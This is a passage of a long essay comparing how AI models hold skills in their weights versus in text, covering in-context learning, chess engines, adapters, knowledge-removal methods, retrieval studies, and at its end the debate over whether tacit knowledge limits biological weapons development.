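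The advantage of reading depends on the model. A smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, did worse at deductions when it read the documents than when it trained on them. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made reading much less effective. All the results come from one family of models, now several generations old, and training on a few thousand short documents is very different from the training that teaches a model English.

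Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers had a model read the documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and consequences, then added these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text often beat reading, even though everything added already followed from the original documents. The model couldn't use a fact in the reverse direction until the training text spelled it out that way.

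### Principle, cost and present ability

If a task needs an operation that a model's weights don't provide, and the model can't build it from operations it has, then instructions can't help even in principle, and the weights have to change. This limit depends on the model, and the universality proofs rule out the stronger claim that some skills are beyond what any model could learn from its context. What a text can teach a model depends on what the model can already do, as Pavese argues about human readers.

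Most of the other differences between training and reading are in how much computation they take. One training pass over a text takes about three times as much computation as reading it once. Training needs many passes, and software can save some of the work of rereading, so a model must use the text more than three times before training saves computation. A skill that a model uses millions of times a day is still likely to take less computation if it is in the weights, while a procedure that changes every month is easier to keep as text. Patel's complaint that the model forgets him after each session is also mostly about computation, since someone could save every session and supply it again.

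Supplying everything works only if the model can use a long text, and current models do this poorly. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of their largest document sets at a time, because more text interfered with its answers. This limit and the low scores on CL-bench reflect what models could do when tested, and no theorem rules out improvement.

Patel's third step is still the hardest to judge, because none of these experiments compares long practice on a job with a full written record of the same practice. The derivatoid experiment comes closest. The model trained on examples kept improving as it got more of them, while the model that read them did not, as Patel would expect. But the test was preliminary and covered only one invented procedure, and the team scored answers by their overlap with the correct formula, not by whether they were right.

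## Can a skill be kept outside as a program, another model or a removable part?

Practice may put things into weights that reading can't, but those weights don't have to be in the model a user is talking to. Some skills don't need trained weights at all. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply without them. Chess is a harder test, and people have built chess players as tables, programs and neural networks.

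### Three ways to play chess

When only a few chess pieces are left, a computer can play perfectly by looking up each position in an endgame table, without having to evaluate it. Programmers build the table by working backwards from every possible checkmate and recording the result of best play from each position. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings, and cover roughly 400 trillion positions. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and estimates of the number of legal positions are around 10^44, so a table for the whole game would need about 10^30 times as many entries.

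A collection of positions from real chess games still misses most of the positions in new games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected about 530 million positions from 10 million online games. When they drew 1,000 games from another month, only 14.7% of the positions were already in the collection, and most of those came from the first few moves.

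Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, calculates its moves by searching through many possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. An earlier version scored them with rules of thumb from human players, so strong chess doesn't require trained parameters. Stockfish 16 uses a specialised neural network for the scoring, but its trained parameters are in the engine, not in the language model that uses it. The language model only has to pass on the position and repeat the engine's move.

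Ruoss and colleagues also moved the skill of the chess engine Stockfish 16 into a network that doesn't search. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every training position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of continuous calculation. They then trained a transformer to predict these estimates. To play, the software chooses the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

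| Player | Searches ahead? | Rating against other programs | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older general language model | No | 1755 | 66.5 |
| Chess transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2054 | 88.9 |
| Chess transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, with search off | No | 2318 | 95.9 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2620 | 99.6 |
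| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Yes | 2713 | 99.8 |

The larger transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against programs is the fair one to compare with Stockfish's. The transformer's fixed weights held much of Stockfish's skill, though a gap of about 400 points remained. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

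The weights also seem to hold something like judgment. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network, trained for playing strength, that correctly evaluated a "fortress" as a draw and found the only move that preserved the draw. In a fortress, the weaker side can't be dislodged as long as it keeps its defences in place.

Keeping a skill behind a service lets the owner refuse requests or switch it off. But the transformer learned only from Stockfish's answers, so someone who collected enough of a service's answers could copy its skill. The transformer was trained on 15.3 billion answers, and a provider would probably notice that many requests.

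### What the main model still has to do

Chess suits this arrangement because the question and the answer are both short. A 77-character string describes the position, and the notation allows only 1,968 different moves.

Even so, the string that describes a position leaves out the earlier moves. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so Ruoss and colleagues needed a workaround to stop their network from repeating positions by accident. A doctor's assistant that consulted a specialist program would have a much bigger version of this problem. It would have to decide which parts of a patient's history to pass on, and that decision takes clinical skill.

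The main model must also call the outside program at the right times, and Co-LMLM often failed to query its store of facts when it needed to. An outside program can therefore replace a skill completely only if someone can specify in advance when to use the program and what input it needs.

### Parts that attach and detach

An adapter keeps a skill in trained parameters but makes those parameters easy to remove. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a block of the model's weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner blocks:

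W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, so removing them restores the original model exactly.

This works only for what the model learned through the adapter, not for what was already in W. If a developer removes a chemistry adapter, the model still has all the chemistry it learned in its original training.

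Some researchers have trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and produce an adapter from it without a separate round of training for each document. The owner can then keep the document as the readable record and make a new adapter when the text changes. Someone would still have to test the adapter to find out how much of the document it had captured.

### Giving a subject its own weights

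To isolate what a model learns in its original training, developers have to intervene during that training. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change the weight to improve the prediction. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers block some of these changes so that text on a chosen subject affects mainly a chosen set of weights. They can later delete those weights.

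Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to make its biology removable. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons, the units in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

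| Articles | Are the reserved weights in use? | Which weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Yes | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | No | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Yes | All |

During training, the researchers switch off the reserved weights for some articles, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

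The resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than a model trained without them. It did worse on biology even than a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, but it predicted the other three subjects better than that model did. It also lost a little general ability, about as much as an ordinary model would lose with 5% less computation.

Training a model on biology articles and then deleting the weights reserved for biology removes more biology knowledge than leaving those articles out of training, because other articles also contain biology. Once the reserved weights have begun to handle a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too.

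Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This is also evidence that a removable part can hold a skill, since using Spanish takes grammar and fluency as well as vocabulary. The loss of general ability was larger here. In a run with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was only as good at English as one trained on filtered text and stopped about 80% of the way through training.

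The team then retrained the Wikipedia model on biology to see how quickly the knowledge came back. It took 92 million tokens to match an ordinary model. A model that had unlearned biology after training, by a standard method, took only 13 million. A model trained without the biology articles took 85 million, so most of the resistance to relearning is what one would expect from a model that had never learned the subject.

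All of these comparisons measure how well the models predict text. The models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, and nobody has shown that a large model would lose the ability to do a biological task.

### Giving each document its own weights

Earlier in 2025, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan) found two problems with a stricter form of gradient routing, which trained one set of neurons on repeated stories and another on everything else. The general neurons learned less because they got nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the other set still harmed the model, because the two sets had trained side by side and each had come to depend on the other's output. Selective Gradient Masking addresses this dependence by switching off the reserved weights for part of the training.

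Their alternative, memorisation sinks, lets the general neurons learn from every document. Each document also switches on its own selection from a pool of extra neurons, called sinks. The general neurons learn what many documents have in common, while the wording of a single document builds up in its sinks, because training on other documents rarely disturbs them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap between how well the model predicted memorised stories and new ones, though a substantial part of the memorisation could still remain in the general neurons. General predictions stayed about as good as those of an ordinary model.

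In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted their earlier method to remove one source at a time. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. A fixed formula picked 100 sinks for each article based on its title, so two articles shared only one or two of them on average.

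To test the removal of an article, researchers switched on the sinks of the most similar other article instead. They then measured the ratio of the probability the model gave to a correct answer to the average it gave to plausible wrong ones. This ratio mostly fell towards zero for facts found only in the removed article, but hardly changed for facts that other articles also contained. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Two methods that change the weights after training damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the intended ones.

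In a second experiment, the researchers treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. With its sinks turned off, the model predicted the books no better than a model that had never seen them, and it relearned them no faster. Within 10 steps, retraining reversed the effects of negative preference optimisation, the method that had damaged other authors' details in the Cornell tests.

The model showed no measurable loss of general ability. It averaged 56.0% on four tests of common sense and basic science, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But it scored only 53% on one of the four, where guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, so these tests would not detect the loss of any advanced skill.

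The tests also switched on the correct article's sinks whenever the model was supposed to know something, whereas a working system would have to choose which sinks to switch on. Switching sinks off does not delete them, so anyone with the weights and the formula could use the article's title to switch them on again.

The owner can set an article's sinks to zero permanently, but other articles use the same neurons. Each deletion would zero one-eightieth of the pool, so after about 55 deletions the remaining articles would have lost half their sinks on average. The published tests used switching and did not measure this damage. The method can remove only sources that were defined before training.

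Selective Gradient Masking divides knowledge by subject label, so it can remove a skill such as Spanish along with the facts. Sinks separate out whatever is specific to one source and leave shared skills in the main model, much as Co-LMLM's annotators did.

### A lookup table that helps with reasoning

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a lookup table built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Engram can help test whether lookup is useful only for facts. If it is, giving a model the table should improve its factual answers more than its reasoning.

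At two of the model's 30 layers, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into addresses in the table. Each address holds a list of numbers, which the model learned in training like any other weights. Possible phrases far outnumber addresses, so different phrases sometimes share one. The model therefore calculates a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the result to use, so it can ignore an entry that doesn't fit the context.

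The researchers compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters, were trained on the same text and used the same amount of computation per token. The ordinary model had 72 "experts", which are sub-networks, and used only a few of them at a time. The other had 55 experts and used the freed parameters for a table.

| Test | Ordinary model | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
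| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| CCPM (matching classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 | +7.5 |

The gains were larger on reasoning than on recall of facts, but the pattern was uneven. Mathematics improved only slightly more than trivia, and WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, improved by only 0.2 points. A Chinese exam benchmark improved by 4.7 points, nearly as much as BBH. The biggest gain was in poetry, where recognising fixed phrases probably helps a lot.

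Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table saves the model work. An ordinary model may need six layers to combine the pieces of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into one person. A model with Engram can recognise a familiar phrase much earlier, which leaves more layers for the rest of the problem. In measurements of internal activity, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the ordinary one, which supports this explanation.

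However, switching the table off harmed factual answers most. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, but that may go too far. If the table identifies Diana and later layers supply her date of birth, removing the table would spoil the answer even though the date was still in the other weights. The model had also never trained without the table, and the researchers warn that this mismatch makes results on more complex tasks hard to interpret.

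As well as facts, a lookup table can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to calculate, just as an endgame table replaces the calculation of a move. Cheng, Guan and colleagues take this further in *Memory Grafting* by filling a table with the internal states that another model produces when it processes common phrases.

Lookup can't replace all of a model's computation, though. In the best models from DeepSeek's smaller experiments, the table held about 20–25% of the parameters not used for any given token, and the experts held the rest. Models with a much larger share in the table did worse, because a table indexed by two or three tokens can't compute what a whole passage implies.

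### What trained parts lose compared with text

A person can read and correct an entry in a text store, but an Engram entry is an unreadable list of numbers, and changing it for one phrase may affect other phrases that share it. Adapters, sinks and reserved weights have the same problem, so their owner can remove a whole part but has no simple way to correct one statement inside it. Unlike a document, a trained part usually works only with the model it was made for.

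It is also hard to know what a trained part contains. Someone checking a text store for a certain protocol can search the text, although the search may miss a paraphrase. With a trained part, researchers have to ask the model questions, try prompts designed to extract the material, and measure how fast the model relearns it. These tests can reveal remaining knowledge, but they can't prove that none is left. The strongest check is to compare the model with one retrained without the material, but this requires the retraining that removable parts are meant to avoid.

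Programs are easier to check than trained parts, though this depends on the program. Anyone can check an endgame table against the rules of chess, one position at a time. A programmer can read Stockfish's search code, but the neural network that scores positions is as hard to read as any other.

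## What does an expert task lose when facts must be looked up?

A model could keep its skills in its weights and read its facts from documents. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, calls such a model a cognitive core. A LessWrong post, *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, quotes his description of it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability."

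The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a practical case for small models that look facts up. He argues that a model small enough to run all day on a phone could research topics and summarise notifications at almost no cost. If an email mentioned a subject its weights didn't cover, a short summary from a search would cost far less than running a model large enough to cover it. Karpathy went further in an October 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that memorised knowledge can hinder a model.

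The main objection, which Goedecke raises himself, is that reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, imagines a version of himself who is just as intelligent but knows far less. He thinks this person would "effectively be kind of dumb", and gives young people as an example.

### What a chess master remembers

The best-known evidence that experts reason with what they remember comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed three players chess positions for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild them from memory. With positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, a master placed about 16 correctly, a good amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. Later experiments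 with more players found that masters do have a small advantage on random positions.

Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single item. He didn't have a better memory in general. Simon and another colleague estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 of these patterns. A player who had to look them up would first have to notice that the position contained one worth looking up.

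This supports the objection only in part. Chase and Simon measured recall, not quality of play, and the patterns are quite different from encyclopedia entries. A master uses the patterns in every game, but knowing who won a tournament in 1924 hardly ever helps anyone choose a move. A cognitive core could keep the patterns and drop the tournament results.

### Four steps in a lookup

Suppose a patient has had a dry cough for weeks, and the cause is a blood-pressure tablet. ACE inhibitors, a common class of these drugs, can have this effect. An assistant that doesn't remember this has to do four things:

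1. **Notice that something is missing.** A lingering cold is a plausible explanation, and nothing in the patient's notes says that the tablets matter.
2. **Frame the query.** A search for "dry cough" mostly finds pages about infections. A search for the drug's name and "side effects" finds the answer.
3. **Judge what comes back.** The page has to be reliable and current, and it has to apply to this drug and this patient.
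4. **Combine the results.** The assistant has to compare the date the cough began with the date the patient started the tablets, and weigh other causes.

Noticing and framing depend most on knowing the field, because both happen before the model retrieves any text. Judging also depends on knowing the field, though a document's date and publisher help. Combining is the closest of the four to a general skill.

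### Noticing the gap

In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a small model searched less than a large one, even though a model that knows less should search more. They tested Qwen 3 models as search agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model with 32 billion parameters searched about three times per question, while the one with 1.7 billion searched 1.7 times. The small model often made up an answer and sometimes formatted a search request incorrectly.

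The researchers first trained the small model on the large one's successful attempts. This raised the small model's score from 42.3 to 47.9 out of 100, compared with 60.3 for the large model. The large model had sometimes relied on its own memory, so the small model was learning to use knowledge it didn't have. When the researchers kept only the attempts in which the large model looked everything up, the small model reached 57.6.

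The researchers then tested whether a model could save effort by searching only when it was unsure. When each model answered from memory the 5% of queries it was most confident about, the large model lost 0.3 points and the small one lost 4.8. At 10%, the losses were 0.6 and 15.0 points, so the small model's memory was too unreliable to use even when the model was most confident.

Always searching is therefore a good rule for a model with little stored knowledge, and Co-LMLM also improved on some tests when its developers forced a lookup. But every HotpotQA question is obviously a request for a fact. In the cough example, an assistant that always searches may still never look up the tablets.

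### When the right document doesn't resemble the question

Most search tests use questions that share words or an obvious meaning with the right document. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,384 questions for which matching on words or obvious meaning doesn't find the right document. Many came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For these, the relevant documents were passages that experts had confirmed were helpful, taken from pages linked in good answers. Other parts of the benchmark required finding a solved mathematics problem that used the same theorem, or the manual page for a feature needed in a programming task.

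Su and colleagues scored search programs from 0 to 100 on how well they placed relevant documents among the first ten results. One leading program scored 59.0 on a standard benchmark and 18.3 on BRIGHT. The best of the 13 programs they tested averaged 22.5 on BRIGHT.

Better queries raised scores by up to 12.2 points. The researchers had GPT-4 identify the problem behind each question, reason about what a useful document would contain and draft an answer, then searched with all of that text. Plain keyword search gained the most, probably because the draft supplied technical terms that the question lacked. Text written by a model with 7 billion parameters also helped keyword search, but did less for the other search programs.

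So it helped to have a fair idea of the answer before searching for the document. That is a problem for a cognitive core, though the experiment doesn't separate GPT-4's knowledge from its reasoning. Another result in the same paper suggests that reasoning mattered more. Su and colleagues trained a search model further on StackExchange text from the collection it had to search, and its average score barely changed, from 20.5 to 20.4. But scores in individual subjects changed a lot. Psychology rose from 19.9 to 30.7, while biology and earth science fell.

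Search programs have improved since then. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 33.8 for the best specialised program, but *QReason* (2026) still uses BRIGHT as a difficult test.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues also gave the search programs to an agent that could read the results and search again. Keyword search had been one of the weakest programs when limited to a single search. When GPT-5-mini wrote the queries and decided when to stop, answers based on keyword search scored 4.42 out of 5 for quality, against 4.43 with the best program. The agent made up for the crude tool by choosing better search terms. GPT-5-mini may also have known much of the material already, which would make the choice of tool matter less.

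Repeated searching doesn't always make up for a bad start. On a question about a plugin for Gazebo, a robot simulator, the agent searched thirteen times without finding either relevant document, then wrongly concluded that the plugin was out of date. On a two-part question about climate records, it searched seven times, always about the same part.

### Retrieval in medicine, one step at a time

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check where retrieval goes wrong. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages. The experts made 80,502 judgments.

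Only 22% of the passages the search found were relevant, and for 31% of the questions it found no relevant passage. The passages supported about a third of the points that a correct answer had to include. The search did worse on exam-style questions (15% of passages relevant) than on patients' questions (28%). The exam-style questions included long case histories, which gave the search program many details to match, and most of these had little to do with the answer.

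The models then had to choose which retrieved passages to cite. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available, and 41% of the passages it cited were relevant. Llama's citations were relevant about as often (43%), but it cited only 28% of the relevant passages available. Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were still correct 95% of the time for GPT-4o and 86% of the time for Llama. GPT-4o's greater knowledge may have protected it from bad evidence.

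Finally, the experts judged that 68% of GPT-4o's answers contained no factual error without retrieval, compared with 62% with it. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, and the share of essential facts its answers covered fell by 5.4 points. GPT-4o's drop amounts to only 12 of 200 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct, so these results are better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

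Kim and colleagues then filtered out irrelevant passages and searched again using the model's first answer as the query. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama's score rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8% with these changes. On the harder MedXpertQA, it rose from 13.6% to 21.8%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on these two tests, but nothing on three others where it already did well.

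Both changes added medical knowledge that the basic system lacked. The filter was a model trained on the experts' judgments of relevance, and the quality of the new query depended on the answer the model could draft from memory. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are now old, and the basic system searched only once, so a current agent would probably do better.

### From borrowed words to passages a model can read

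Nearest-neighbour language models, which *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced, largely leave out the step of combining results. Before each new token, the software searches a store for places where the preceding text was similar. It notes which tokens came next in those places and mixes them into the model's own prediction:

p(next token) = λ × p(from the store) + (1 − λ) × p(from the model)

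Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, set λ, the weight given to the store's prediction, between 0.1 and 0.3, so the model's own prediction always counted for more. A store of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews made Llama 2 better at predicting Wikipedia text, lowering its perplexity from 10.6 to 9.7. But the same store lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.8 to 12.1. A store of mathematics textbooks also lowered it, to 13.5. The stores had little effect on most other reasoning scores, which rose or fell by a point or less.

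The researchers then made sure the right answer was always among the retrieved tokens. On HotpotQA, Llama 3's score doubled, but only to 49.9 out of 100. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The store held the two facts in separate paragraphs, and the search returned *Stargate* actors. The method only changes the odds of the next word and never puts the paragraphs in the context, where the model could compare them.

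Ordinary retrieval does put them there, and it helps on much harder tests if the store is good enough. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a store called CompactDS from about 380 billion words of filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics and forum discussions. They removed paragraphs that closely matched a test question. For each question, the software put ten passages in the context of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's scores rose from 39.8 to 53.1 on MMLU Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects), from 46.9 to 55.9 on MATH (competition problems), and from 29.9 to 32.4 on GPQA (graduate-level science).

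The model's score depended on what the store contained. Averaged over all the tests, the model scored 48.3 without retrieval, at most 49.4 with only Wikipedia, 51.3 with only textbooks, 51.6 with only mathematics, and 55.1 with the full store. With Google Search, it scored 51.3. The mathematics collection included theorems and proofs, so like a skill file it could supply methods as well as facts. The gain on MATH therefore doesn't mean that the model had lacked only facts.

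### A small model with a library against a large one without

Lyu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which has about nine times as many parameters. Their results show how much of the gap between the two models the store closed:

| Test | 8B alone | 8B with store | 70B alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 74% |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 35% |
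| AGI Eval (exams such as the SAT and LSAT) | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 18% |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 13% |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 7% |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 0% |

The small model with a library scored close to the large 70B model on broad exam questions, but stayed near the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's graduate physics and chemistry questions. These are designed so that non-experts can't answer them even with web access. The 70B model is from a later release, so some of its lead may come from better training rather than size.

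The store didn't help the 70B model on GPQA either, and the model's scores fell by 2 to 5 points in all three subjects. But QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, improved from 58.1 to 63.1 on a selection of the best GPQA questions. A model may need to be able to work through a problem to benefit from the passages.

The store may also have held the right passages while the search missed them. To test this on the exam benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues used the correct answer to pick the three most helpful of 100 retrieved passages. The 8B model then averaged 71.2, slightly above the 70B model's 70.1 and well above its best normal result of 63.0. No real system can choose passages this way, and some of the passages may only have nudged the model towards the right option. Still, poor selection probably explains a good deal of what looked like weak reasoning on these exams. Lyu and colleagues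 did not report this test for GPQA or MATH.

The medical results show a similar gap. Even with both improvements to retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B reached at most 76.2% on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. GPT-4o scored 92.2% from memory.

Search helps far more than size when a model could not have memorised the facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on obscure events from the 90 days before the questions were written. MiniMax M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, scored 28.0 with search, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored under 2 without it. MiniMax M2.5 is still a large model, but a larger memory adds almost nothing on questions about such recent events.

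### The same model without the memory

A small model usually has less skill and less knowledge than a large one, so comparing the two can't show which shortfall hurts the small model's performance more. *LiveBrowseComp* avoids this problem by testing the same models on facts they could have learned and on facts too recent for them to have learned.

The older facts came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long web searches. Models could answer many of them without searching. With no tools and four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right at least once. When models did search, they were often checking a guess, since more than half of their queries started from something they had generated themselves rather than something they had read.

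With search, eleven models scored between 51 and 77 on BrowseComp but between 28 and 43 on the recent questions, an average drop of 29 points. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of one and 31% of the other.

Part of the fall is the loss of answers the models had already memorized, so it doesn't prove that they search badly. The people who solved 31% were trained annotators who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Most of the models did as well or better on the recent questions, where they had no answers to recall. This is encouraging for a cognitive core, but the models were missing only three months of obscure news. Their weights still held basic knowledge of earthquakes, films and software companies, which could guide their searches.

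The models were also poor at using the evidence they found. In an analysis of four models, after a model found supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. When the researchers removed every supporting document from the collection, models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% with no search at all. Misleading pages seem to have led them away from answers they would otherwise have got right. Some of the drop might also come from models declining to answer without evidence, which would be desirable in a medical assistant.

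### Missing facts or missing skill?

Researchers can test which is missing by giving a model the right passages and seeing whether it can answer. Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that their 32-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and gave the evidence it had found to the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The small model got 74.7% right, so it could use the evidence on most of these questions but still failed on about a quarter.

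The gap between the small and large models was wider when the searches were harder. After training to always search, the small model nearly matched the large one on HotpotQA. But it scored 10.0 to the large model's 21.0 on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, and 25.2 to 36.6 on Frames, which needs several rounds of searching and reasoning. Both models had the same documents and search tool, so access to facts doesn't explain the difference. The large model was better at deciding what to look for or at combining what it found, and its wider knowledge may have helped with both.

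A model that already knows a field may gain little from documents about it. On BRIGHT's StackExchange questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers scored 77.7 with no documents and 81.8 with documents that experts had chosen. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, search and other tools added only 6 to 9 points for three of the models in the *LiveBrowseComp* study. On BrowseComp, search and other tools added 28.5 points for one of those three models.

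So the gap is smallest on questions where a passage can supply most of the answer. It stays wide on problems that take many steps to solve, where the main shortage seems to be skill. It also stays wide on searches where the question gives little clue about where to look. In those searches, the missing knowledge is often the background needed to think of a query, rather than the answer itself.

The small models in these experiments were trained in the usual way, so they are short of both facts and skills. A fair test of a cognitive core would need a model with a large model's skills but few of its facts, and the LMLMs that come closest are too small for expert work. Even a successful core would probably have to keep a good deal of knowledge about each field in its weights. For the patient with the cough, it would need to remember that blood-pressure drugs can cause coughing, but it could look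 up which ones do and how often.

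## Is biological weapons capability limited by facts or by hands-on skill?

An assistant with little medical knowledge lacks the knowledge to choose what to look up. A beginner in a biology laboratory has the same problem and must also do the work by hand, perhaps for the first time. Researchers who study weapons have argued for decades about whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of hands-on skill does more to stop people from making biological weapons.

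The answer affects how much danger a language model adds. If would-be attackers mainly lack information, a model that supplies it could help them a lot, and a model without it would be much safer. If they mainly lack practised technique, written advice from any source may not help them much. Some laboratory knowledge is between the two, because nobody has written it down but somebody could. Much of the disagreement is about how much knowledge of this kind there is.

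### Programmes that had the documents

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for hands-on skill as a barrier, using nuclear weapons as their example. Designers they interviewed at American weapons laboratories described relying on judgement that newcomers took years to learn from experienced colleagues. Soviet scientists had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from spies, but did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists, some of whom had worked on the American project, did not test their own bomb until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working for long enough, they would die without passing on their skill, and nuclear weapons could in that sense be uninvented.

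Both countries also had to build the factories that make a bomb's fuel, so missing know-how explains only part of the delays. In a 1960s experiment that isolates know-how better, the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a design that experts found credible. But nobody built it, so the experiment tested only the work that can be done on paper.

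Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, applied the argument to biology. She interviewed the scientists who made a virus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. Many commentators took their result to mean that anyone could now do the same. Vogel found that one preparation, which the published paper described briefly, depended on a hands-on skill that members of the laboratory taught one another in person.

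Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University studied whole weapons programmes. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes her as one of the main researchers to stress how the need for tacit knowledge and organisation has held back states and terrorists. Her 2014 book describes a Soviet factory that needed years to reproduce a weapon developed elsewhere, even with written procedures and help from experienced staff. It also covers the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists but failed in its biological attacks.

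According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, written after a dispute over bird-flu research, most official threat assessments focused on technical details and gave too little attention to the social and scientific conditions that shape what terrorists can do.

These cases are good evidence that documents alone are not enough, but much weaker evidence that the programmes lacked hands-on skill. Weapons programmes are secretive, and secrecy stops colleagues from sharing knowledge they could easily put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself treats poor organisation as a separate obstacle. These programmes had no language models to consult, and some of what they lacked was probably what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which a well-informed adviser could have supplied in conversation.

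### The claim that the barrier is overstated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the belief that tacit knowledge is a barrier to developing biological weapons creates a false sense of security. They give three kinds of evidence.

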